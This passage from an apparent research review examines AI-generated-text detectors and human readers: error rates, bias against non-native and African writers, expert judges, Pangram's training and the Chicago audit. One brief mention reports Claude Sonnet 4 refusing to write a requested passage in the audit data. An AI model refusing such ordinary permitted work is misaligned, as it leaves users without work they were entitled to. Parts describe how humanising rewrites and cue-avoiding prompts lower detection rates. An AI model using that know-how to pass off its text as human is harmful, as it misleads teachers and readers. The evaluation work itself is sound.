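| 1% | 3% | 72% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the essay by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For OpenAI's classifier this ratio is 2.9, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 9 into roughly 1 to 3. If the false positive rate were 0.1% and the true positive rate stayed the same, the ratio would be 260. Even then, more than a quarter of flags would be false if one essay in a hundred were machine-written.

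OpenAI could not have achieved the figures in the second column just by raising its threshold, because recall would have fallen too. But a false positive rate of 0.1% is now plausible. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured a rate close to zero for the commercial detector Pangram.

A missing flag from OpenAI's classifier was very weak evidence that a person had written the essay. Of the school's 893 unflagged essays, 74 (8.3%) were machine-written, compared with 10% of all its essays.

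The risk to honest students also grows with the number of essays they submit. If a detector wrongly flagged 9% of human-written essays and its errors were independent, a student who wrote ten essays would have a 61% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a student whose prose looks machine-like in one essay is likely to write the next one the same way.

### The TOEFL essays

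In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) looked for a cluster of this kind. From a Chinese educational forum, they took 91 essays written in 2020 or earlier for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. For comparison, they used 88 essays by US eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

In March 2023 they ran both sets through Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a detector listed as OpenAI's. Its web address shows that this last one was OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, not the classifier released that January.

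On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

A flag is therefore weaker evidence of machine writing in a learner's essay than in an American pupil's. Suppose a tenth of the essays in each group are machine-written and a detector catches every one. At these false positive rates, 68% of the flags on the American pupils' essays would be correct, but only 15% of the flags on the learners' essays would be. A teacher who knew only the detector's overall accuracy would not know to trust the flags on learners' essays less.

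One set consists of exam essays posted on a Chinese forum and the other of American schoolwork, so the writers differ in age, task and training as well as first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that part of the measured bias against some groups may come from the conditions in which they usually write. Exam candidates, whatever their first language, have good reason to write formally and follow a rigid template.

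### Low perplexity as the explanation

Liang and colleagues attribute the false positives to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their words easier for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others, as measured with GPT-2 XL. Most of the detectors also used GPT-2, so this result is better evidence of how the detectors work than of how learners write.

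The team also examined 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035 in a one-sided test). A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is fairly weak.

The team also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of flagged essays fell from 61% to 12%. They then asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the average share of flagged essays rose from 5% to 57%.

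The result for the American essays is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had reworded all of them and the detectors may have picked up traces of its work. Emi (2025), writing for Pangram in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, criticises the team for counting texts modified by a model as human. This objection doesn't explain the TOEFL result, though. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had reworked them, so they must have been reacting to the wording and not to a machine's involvement. The same detectors flagged at most 13% of ChatGPT's own college essays once it had made them more literary, a lower rate than for the learners' original essays.

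Rewording by ChatGPT has since had the opposite effect. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a study in which 97% to 100% of human-written letters passed as human, but 75% to 85% were flagged after ChatGPT had polished them. One likely reason is that some newer detectors look for this kind of editing. GPTZero's "AI written" label, for example, now includes human text that a model has rewritten. A learner who polished an essay with a chatbot because of the 2023 result could now have it flagged for that polishing.

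Human editing avoids this difficulty because it changes the wording without a machine. Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. The pairs came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the three researchers. The table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that each detector wrongly flagged, for nine of the 13 detectors.

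| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

If non-native wording caused the flags, editing by a native speaker should have removed some of them. Editing halved the flag rate for the MAGE classifier but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. Log-likelihood, which measures nearly the same thing as perplexity, shifted slightly towards "machine". Correcting grammatical mistakes makes a text more predictable to a language model, and this may have outweighed the effect of any improvement in vocabulary.

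The rates near 100% do not show bias against non-native writers, because Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison and the edited copies fared just as badly. Those detectors' thresholds were probably wrong for academic prose in general.

Binoculars, which corrects for how predictable the context is, had also done well in its developers' own test. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) reports 99.67% accuracy on essays from a website for learners of English, with or without grammar corrections. Low perplexity is still a plausible reason why the detectors of early 2023 misclassified learners' essays, but it does not predict how other detectors will classify them.

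### Later tests on learners' writing

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample and a fairer comparison. The team collected 41,743 persuasive essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12, 10,664 of them by English-language learners. They ran 16 open detectors and controlled for each essay's length and perplexity.

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays more machine-like scores on average. The effect was usually small, and only four detectors had one that was both statistically significant and meaningfully large by the team's standard. Ghostbuster, Zippy and a version of DeTeCtive trained on MAGE had the three widest gaps. They were also poor at detecting machine-written school essays, with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.26 and 0.48. Desklib, the most accurate at 0.99, had almost no gap. Across all 16, more accurate detectors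 tended to be less biased.

Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one flagged White learners significantly more often. But the sample had 9,443 non-White learners and 1,221 White ones, and a difference of the same size is harder to establish in the smaller group. Most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often and Black pupils less often.

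For commercial detectors, the best evidence comes from university applications. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. Three of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT could have played much part, and GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those years. The false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The team counted only high-confidence verdicts, and found similar main results with Pangram. (GPTZero gave them free access.)

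By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Given the earlier essays, this gap more likely reflects greater AI use by international applicants than bias in the detector. A flag is also more credible in a pool where most applicants submit at least one machine-written essay than in one where hardly anyone does.

The detector companies' own figures are also low. The table combines results from Emi and GPTZero.

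| Detector | Learners' texts | Wrongly flagged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 25,021, including the 91 TOEFL essays | 8 (0.03%) | 0.01% of texts in general |
| GPTZero, earlier version | The 91 TOEFL essays | 1, plus 6 marked "possible AI content" | None |
| GPTZero 5.0 | 914 US school essays | 0 | 0 of 8,984 essays by other pupils |
| Turnitin | Texts of at least 300 words | 1.4% | 1.3% of native speakers' texts |

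Emi says that Pangram's false positive rate for English learners is not significantly higher than its general rate. But if the general rate is exactly 0.01%, 25,021 texts should produce two or three false flags, and the eight observed would be unlikely by chance. In practice, the difference is only five or six texts in 25,000.

Turnitin, which sells its detector to schools and universities, set its 300-word minimum after finding too many false positives on shorter texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company found a significant difference between native and non-native writers on texts below that length. People and detectors may also mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's, but the same paper describes the existing evidence for this as anecdotal.

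In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, doubts Pangram's claim of no false positives on 25,996 US school essays. She argues that a perfect score usually points to a fault in the test, such as test essays that were also in the training data. The score is less suspicious than she suggests, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.01% would have no false positives on a set of that size about 7% of the time. But the essays are public, and outsiders cannot check whether Pangram trained on them.

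Training data may be the main reason for the improvement. Jiang, a researcher at the testing company ETS, and colleagues built detectors that were close to 100% accurate on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Emi reports that the team found no bias against non-native writers, even though the detectors used perplexity as one of their features, and attributes this to the non-native essays in the training set. A classifier trained on many learners' essays labelled "human" can learn not to treat simple wording as proof of machine writing.

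Much higher rates are still cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review focused on medical students, reports a median false positive rate across six studies of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers. Such a median is little help to a school choosing a detector, because Park and colleagues got results ranging from 0% to 100% on the same manuscripts.

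### African writers of English

In 2026 the argument extended to fluent writers, after accusations that several African authors had used AI. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* argues that schools in Nigeria, Kenya and other former British colonies taught a correct, formal English that Americans may now mistake for a chatbot's. It cites the Stanford result but grants that newer tools may perform differently. But that result came from exam essays on a Chinese forum, and people educated in English may write differently.

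The magazine's archive offered a more direct test. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that a blogger called Cremieux ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. Flags first appeared in articles from 2024 and became much more common in 2025 and 2026. If formal African English were enough to set off Pangram, it should have flagged some of the older articles too. Some of the 150 may date from 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, but any machine-written articles among them could only have added flags.

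Finding no false positives in 150 articles is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%. Pangram's training data might also have included these articles as examples of human writing. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

There is much less evidence on fiction. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, ran two stories by a Zimbabwean author, from 2018 and 2021, through Pangram, which classified both as human. Two stories by one author cannot establish an error rate for African fiction. Chakrabarty also dismisses the Stanford result as out of date, partly by claiming that GPTZero did not exist in 2023. GPTZero did exist then and was one of the seven detectors in the study, though the company's later figures suggest that it has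 improved a great deal.

All these tests on African writing used Pangram, so they do not show that any other detector is fair to African writers. They also do not examine how people use detectors. Bender objects to the demand that Black authors prove their credibility to impossible standards, and Emi accepts that teachers may run a detector more often on students they already suspect. A detector might wrongly flag 1% of the honest essays it checks, whoever wrote them. If a college ran it on every essay by international students but only one in ten by other students, it would wrongly flag ten in every thousand honest essays by international students and one in every thousand by the others.

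## How well human readers detect machine text

A teacher who runs a detector only on suspicious essays has already judged them by reading them. Early studies gave little reason to trust such judgements. In TuringBench, for example, crowd workers picked out the machine-written article in only 51% of pairs. But in a 2025 experiment, a panel of five freelancers misjudged one of 300 articles.

### Untrained readers and GPT-3

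For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read five passages, some written by people and some by a model, and rated them on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news and recipes, cut off at the end of a sentence after about 100 words. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 XL and 49.9% when it was GPT-3.

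The second result does show a lack of skill, because the workers labelled about 36% of GPT-3's passages as machine-written and, judging by the published figures, about 35% of the human ones. They still answered "definitely" about half the time. Their reasons mostly concerned spelling, grammar and style, and different workers cited the same feature for opposite verdicts. One worker judged a GPT-3 story to be human-written because they thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son.

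Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training on new workers. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice passages and explanations, and 53% with three human-machine pairs. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference, and only when the team pooled the results for all three kinds of writing. The training took a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of longer practice.

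### Five expert readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used longer texts and newer generators. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had models write 150 more from the same titles and subtitles. Readers judged the articles in five batches of 60 and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict, without being told which answers were right.

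In the first batch, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-generated. Five readers who often used models for writing and editing flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles and 3% of the human ones. The first group was almost as confident as the second, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

The paper's title credits the experts' accuracy to frequent use of ChatGPT, but Russell and colleagues also selected the experts by testing them. After one of the five readers in their pilot did very well, they looked for similar readers and found ten people who often used language models and had edited the models' output. They gave these ten people five articles that most of the pilot readers had misjudged. Five passed, and four of those then judged at least 90% of the whole batch correctly. Six of the ten therefore had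 the right background but did not qualify. The experts' scores on the first batch are somewhat inflated because it was used to select them, so the other four batches are a fairer test.

The table gives the percentage of articles that readers and detectors flagged. For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. For the "humanised" batch, OpenAI's o1-pro received a list of the experts' cues, with instructions to avoid them. The last column averages the five batches.

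| Reader or detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Average single expert | 93 | 94 | 95 | 79 | 74 | 5.6 |
| Pangram, version for humanised text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 2.7 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2.0 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 97 | 100 | 77 | 47 | 0.7 |
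| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 97 | 57 | 87 | 23 | 2.0 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93 | 60 | 73 | 7 | 1.3 |
| RADAR | 67 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The majority made one mistake, judging an article by o1-pro to be human-written. It flagged none of the 150 human articles as machine-generated, but its underlying false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Voting accounts for much of this success. If each expert wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles and their mistakes were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag the same human article only about once in 600 articles. A teacher marking alone lacks this protection. One expert wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. Another, who had qualified with 54 right answers out of 60, caught only five of o1-pro's 30 articles and none of the humanised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of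 a human author.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, often citing a word such as "testament", "crucial" or "vibrant". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%. They noticed the pattern "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three items. They also looked for vaguely optimistic endings and for quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article. Journalists repeated "says", while models varied it with "notes" and "explains". One expert watched for names, a useful clue because 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

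Paraphrasing may have made GPT-4o's articles easier to recognise. The experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals, probably because GPT-4o added more of the words it uses often. The humanised articles had fewer of these words, but four of the five experts still detected at least 87% of those articles.

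These percentages describe the reasons readers gave, and people don't always know why they reached a verdict. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories after the researchers checked its work on a small sample.

### Practice, length, pay and style

Clark's workers and Russell's experts differed in experience and pay, and they read texts of different lengths by different generators, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered. The comparison within Russell's first batch is more useful, because experts and non-experts read the same articles for the same $2 each. The four non-experts did no better than chance on chatbot articles averaging over 600 words, so longer texts, better pay and a chatbot's style are not enough without a capable reader. But because the experts had to pass a test, the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of talent or editing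 skill.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on whether feedback improves detection. 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. A person wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair. This group averaged 65% correct, against 55% for the rest, and its odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair.

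How often participants used AI made no significant difference in either group. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, likewise found little effect when they asked 390 Japanese readers specifically about using language models for writing, but each reader saw only one human text, so the study is a weak test of skill. Feedback may explain why Russell's experts were different. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows where each one came from and so builds up labelled examples, like those used to train a classifier, while someone who asks for recipes has less reason to study the prose.

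The evidence on length is less direct, because none of these experiments gave the same readers the same articles at different lengths. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages who worked with language models or did research on them. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, but it was only 50.1% on single Arabic tweets. Length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was also only 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts. Most tasks used pairs, which are usually easier to judge than single texts. The study also included no lay readers, so it cannot show how much expertise contributed.

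None of these studies varied only the pay, either. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for about seven minutes' work, and Russell's readers earned roughly $15 to $30 an hour. The bonus in the Turing tests by Rahimov and colleagues doubled the tester's fee, but other conditions changed too.

How well readers detect machine text probably depends a good deal on the generator's style. Clark's study used GPT-3, a base model that continued three human samples and so had human prose to imitate, while Russell's used chatbots writing in their own style. One Italian reader in Wang's study recognised 88% of news articles by a small Italian version of Llama, 99.7% by the much larger Llama 3 405B and 100% by GPT-4o. Better models therefore may not write more like people, though the reader may also have improved with practice. In RAID, detectors also usually identified text from chat models more easily than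 text from base models. The studies suggest that chatbots have a recognisable style, but that most people need labelled examples to learn it.

### Readers facing the models of 2026

Professional knowledge of a subject is a poor substitute for those examples. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) asked eight urologists to read 60 abstracts of 15 urology studies. For each study, they read the published abstract and one written by each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists flagged 49% of the machine abstracts and 38% of the human ones as machine-written.

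The urologists flagged 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as machine-written, compared with 40% of Claude's and 38% of the human ones. They agreed with one another no more often than chance, so a majority vote would have helped little, and their confidence did not indicate who was right. An abstract with four fixed sections and a word limit leaves a writer little room for style, so the results may reflect the format as much as the models.

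Other professions have done about as badly. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts were right about 60% of the time on medical reports, while a trained classifier was 98% accurate. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. At that rate, they would wrongly suspect about 36% of honest authors.

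One reader did much better with a recent model after a briefing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), a student judged 120 introductions to linguistics papers, half of them written by Claude Opus 4.8. The student had learned a standard scheme in which an introduction establishes a topic, points out a gap in earlier work and presents the new study. Models nearly always included all three steps, while 28% of the human authors omitted at least one.

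The student classified 108 of the 120 introductions correctly, catching 54 of Claude's 60 and wrongly flagging six of the 60 human ones. The student caught all 30 of the Claude introductions whose prompt had explained the scheme, and 24 of the 30 written from an ordinary prompt. The student cited structure as a reason in 118 cases and style in only 15. But the briefing summarised differences that the researchers had found in the same collection of papers, so it might help less with other texts. The student could also see the wording of each text, which may have influenced the student more than the stated reasons suggest.

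### Cues that count against human authors

Readers without labelled examples often rely on false ideas about how machines write. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that readers of personal profiles took family words and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author, although both were just as common in machine-written profiles. Readers judged machine-written profiles designed to fit these beliefs as more human than human-written ones.

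Milička's participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Among those without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the human passage was more readable, compared with about three times higher for those with feedback. The group without feedback was also least accurate at the highest level of confidence, where it scored below 50%. A teacher's certainty is therefore poor evidence against a student unless someone has tested that teacher's judgement.

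Russell's non-experts treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models do. The first two beliefs would make them more likely to mistake the writing of anyone who had learned a formal style of English at school for a machine's. Experts had a milder version of the same problem. They mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for false positives, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". People used these words long before chatbots did, so a single one is weak evidence of machine text.

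Public accusations carry the same uncertainty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews by people who suspected that a book was AI-generated, but does not establish whether they had recognised machine writing or misjudged a human author.

### Language models as judges

Russell and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge their articles by reasoning step by step with a guide based on the experts' cues. It caught at least 87% of the machine articles in the first four batches but only 3% of the humanised ones, and it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human articles.

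*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. It used transcripts of 557 pairs of conversations from Turing tests in which a person had questioned one human and one machine. Judges had to decide which conversation in each pair was with the human. GPTZero was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78%, GPT-5.5 76% and human judges 55%.

Telling the hidden machine to play an introverted student who knew internet culture lowered Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% and that of human judges from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, while Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time. Most of the other hidden machines were models from 2024 and early 2025, so the AI judges may have been trained on similar text.

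The best language models now match trained classifiers at detecting machine-written text in ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a plain prompt and a single document, without examples or web access. Across 24 public datasets, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a trained classifier, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers, Emi, works for Pangram. On a smaller sample that included texts of mixed origin, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

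Claude Opus 5.5 could also name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 20% of texts by models from eight other laboratories. Recent chatbots evidently still have recognisable styles, although the urologists could not tell Claude's abstracts from human ones.

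## Pangram and the University of Chicago audit

Pangram, the trained classifier that did about as well as the best language models in that test, comes from a company of the same name in Brooklyn. The company has published two technical papers on how it trains the classifier. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, compared Pangram with three other detectors and found that Pangram made almost no errors.

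### Retraining on false positives

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a starting pool of about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier. Reviews account for 15 million of them, books for 7 million and scientific papers for 3 million, but only 23,000 are pieces of student writing. Emi and Spero kept 4 million texts out of training to measure false positives.

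A classifier also needs machine texts to train on, and it can easily learn their topics or lengths instead of their style. Emi and Spero therefore have a language model write a "mirror" of each human text in the training set, on the same subject and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the star rating, the name of the business and the number of words. For an essay, the model suggests a title for the human essay, then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts include the opening sentences of the human text, which pushes the model towards that writer's style. They also remove giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay".

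Adding more texts of this kind soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples per kind of writing, and even a million examples in total did not lift it above 98%. Emi and Spero think that most texts are so easy to classify that the network learns almost nothing from them. Their solution was to search the pool for difficult ones:

1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
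2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and find the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each kind of writing and generate a mirror for each.
4. Add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set and retrain.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

If the classifier flags a person's stiffly worded hotel review as machine-written, hard negative mining adds that review, labelled human, to the next round of training, along with a machine's review of the same hotel. Stiff wording no longer separates the two classes, so the network has to learn some other difference.

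On the texts kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These texts came from the same datasets as the training pool, so the rates may be higher on other writing. Email was a better test because Emi and Spero had left it out of training entirely. The rate there started at 6.6%, but the report gives two figures for the rate after mining, 0.00% and 0.8%. The report also omits the effect of mining on recall. A classifier that trains on more and more human texts of this kind could flag too little machine-generated text.

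Mirrors should also help a classifier detect text from unfamiliar models. A classifier that cannot rely on topic or length has to use habits of wording, and models from different companies share many of these. Emi and Spero tested seven open models whose text was not in the training data, and Pangram caught at least 99.6% of the texts from each at a false positive rate of 1%. But some of these models were partly familiar. Vicuna, for instance, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

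Pangram has had more trouble detecting text from newer models. In May 2026 the company acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and it released version 3.3 mainly to catch more of it. How well the classifier recognises new models therefore depends partly on how quickly the company retrains it.

### EditLens and partly machine-edited text

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change text the user had supplied. Pangram's classifier at the time gave nearly all texts edited by a chatbot a score close to 0 or 1, however much the chatbot had changed. The EditLens model instead estimates the amount of change.

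Its training labels come from pairs of texts, a human original and a version that a language model has edited. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues tried compares phrases:

amount of editing = 1 − (phrases in the edited text that closely match the original / all phrases in the edited text)

Phrases match if their vectors are similar enough, so replacing a word with a synonym may not count as a change. If an edited paragraph contains 40 phrases and 30 of them match the original, the amount of editing is 0.25. Deleting half the paragraph would count as no editing, because every remaining phrase would match. The other measure compares the vectors of the two whole texts.

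Once trained, EditLens needs only the edited text. It assigns a probability to each of four levels of editing, then averages the levels' values, weighted by those probabilities, to get a score. If the levels had values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and their probabilities were 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 0.43.

Thai and colleagues trained EditLens on 60,000 texts, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write and edit the machine versions. In their tests, EditLens was 94.0% accurate at separating human texts from texts that a model had written or edited, compared with 80.7% for Pangram's older classifier. At separating fully machine-written texts from all the others, the best version of EditLens was 96.4% accurate and the older classifier 92.3%. The comparison with Binoculars is less useful, because its accuracy of 68.6% and F1 of 0.814 on the first task are exactly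 what a program that flagged every text would score.

What EditLens detects in an edited text is less clear. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no consistent trace of AI editing in 14 measurements of style. But some words were much more common in edited text than in human text, including "notably" (27 times as often) and "consequently" (21 times as often). EditLens can detect such words, which may put people who use them naturally at a disadvantage. *MixDetect* (2026), a program that estimates editing word by word, gives overall scores that closely follow those of EditLens, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, although both programs could be making the same mistakes.

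Pangram has used EditLens in its product since version 3. According to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the product labels a text human if its score is 0.25 or less, AI if it is 0.75 or more, and "lightly" or "moderately" AI-assisted if it is in between.

Pangram 4 followed later in 2026, and The Decoder reports the company's claim that it makes one mistake in 24,000 documents. Desai and colleagues tested version 4.1 for their December paper. That version labels a text AI-assisted only when the amount of editing passes a certain threshold, whereas one of their benchmarks counts text as machine prose even if a model changed just 2% of the words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the company's documentation for 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists. A paper that a scholar writes in French and has a model translate into English is therefore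 outside the detector's intended use.

### The Chicago audit's texts

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and, for comparison, OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote the same number of passages on the same subjects, 7,968 in total.

| Kind of text | Human passages | Average words, human | Average words, GPT-4.1 |
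|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 1,038 |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 458 |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 77 |
| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 197 |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 834 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 129 |

The human and machine texts are well matched in length, but other clues could still tell them apart. Some of the old novels have no full stops, so a formula for reading difficulty put the human excerpts at grade 45 on average and the machine ones at about grade 8 to 10. Chatbots rarely write page after page without a full stop, so those excerpts should be easy to recognise as human. Novels make up half of the human corpus, so they have a large effect on the overall false positive rate. One of the published machine examples is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write the requested passage, which would be easy to flag.

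Jabarian's work received funding from the Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence at the university's Booth School of Business, the Becker-Friedman Institute's programme in behavioural economics, and the Google Cloud Research Program. Both authors declared no financial or personal conflicts of interest. Google makes Gemini, one of the four generators, but none of the detectors.

### Error rates in the audit

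The table gives the results with every detector's threshold at 0.5. The last four columns show the share of machine texts that each detector missed.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
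| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. GPTZero missed fewer machine texts than Pangram for three of the four generators, but it wrongly flagged 14 human passages. OpenAI's detector missed few machine texts only because it flagged nearly everything.

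Jabarian and Imas emphasise a different set of figures, in which Pangram also misses almost no machine-written text. For these, they set each detector's threshold separately for each kind of text, choosing the value that best distinguished the human and machine passages in the corpus. Pangram's thresholds range from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels. Ordinary users can't tune a detector this way because they don't know which passages are machine-written, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide to everyday use.

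The audit also separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 of them human-written. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, but no blog posts or news items. It caught most of the machine-written passages. At worst, it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news items, which probably means two out of nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same items and up to 20% of restaurant reviews. OriginalityAI rejected some passages as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test.

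They then put all the machine texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to look human-written. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any group and none of the novels or résumés. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

### Comparing detectors under a policy cap

A score of 0.5 can mean different things in different detectors, so giving them all the same threshold is not a fair comparison. Jabarian and Imas propose that a school or company first decide what share of human texts it will allow to be wrongly flagged, a limit they call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold as low as the cap allows, and the best detector is the one that misses the fewest machine texts. The table shows the range of misses across the four generators.

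| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
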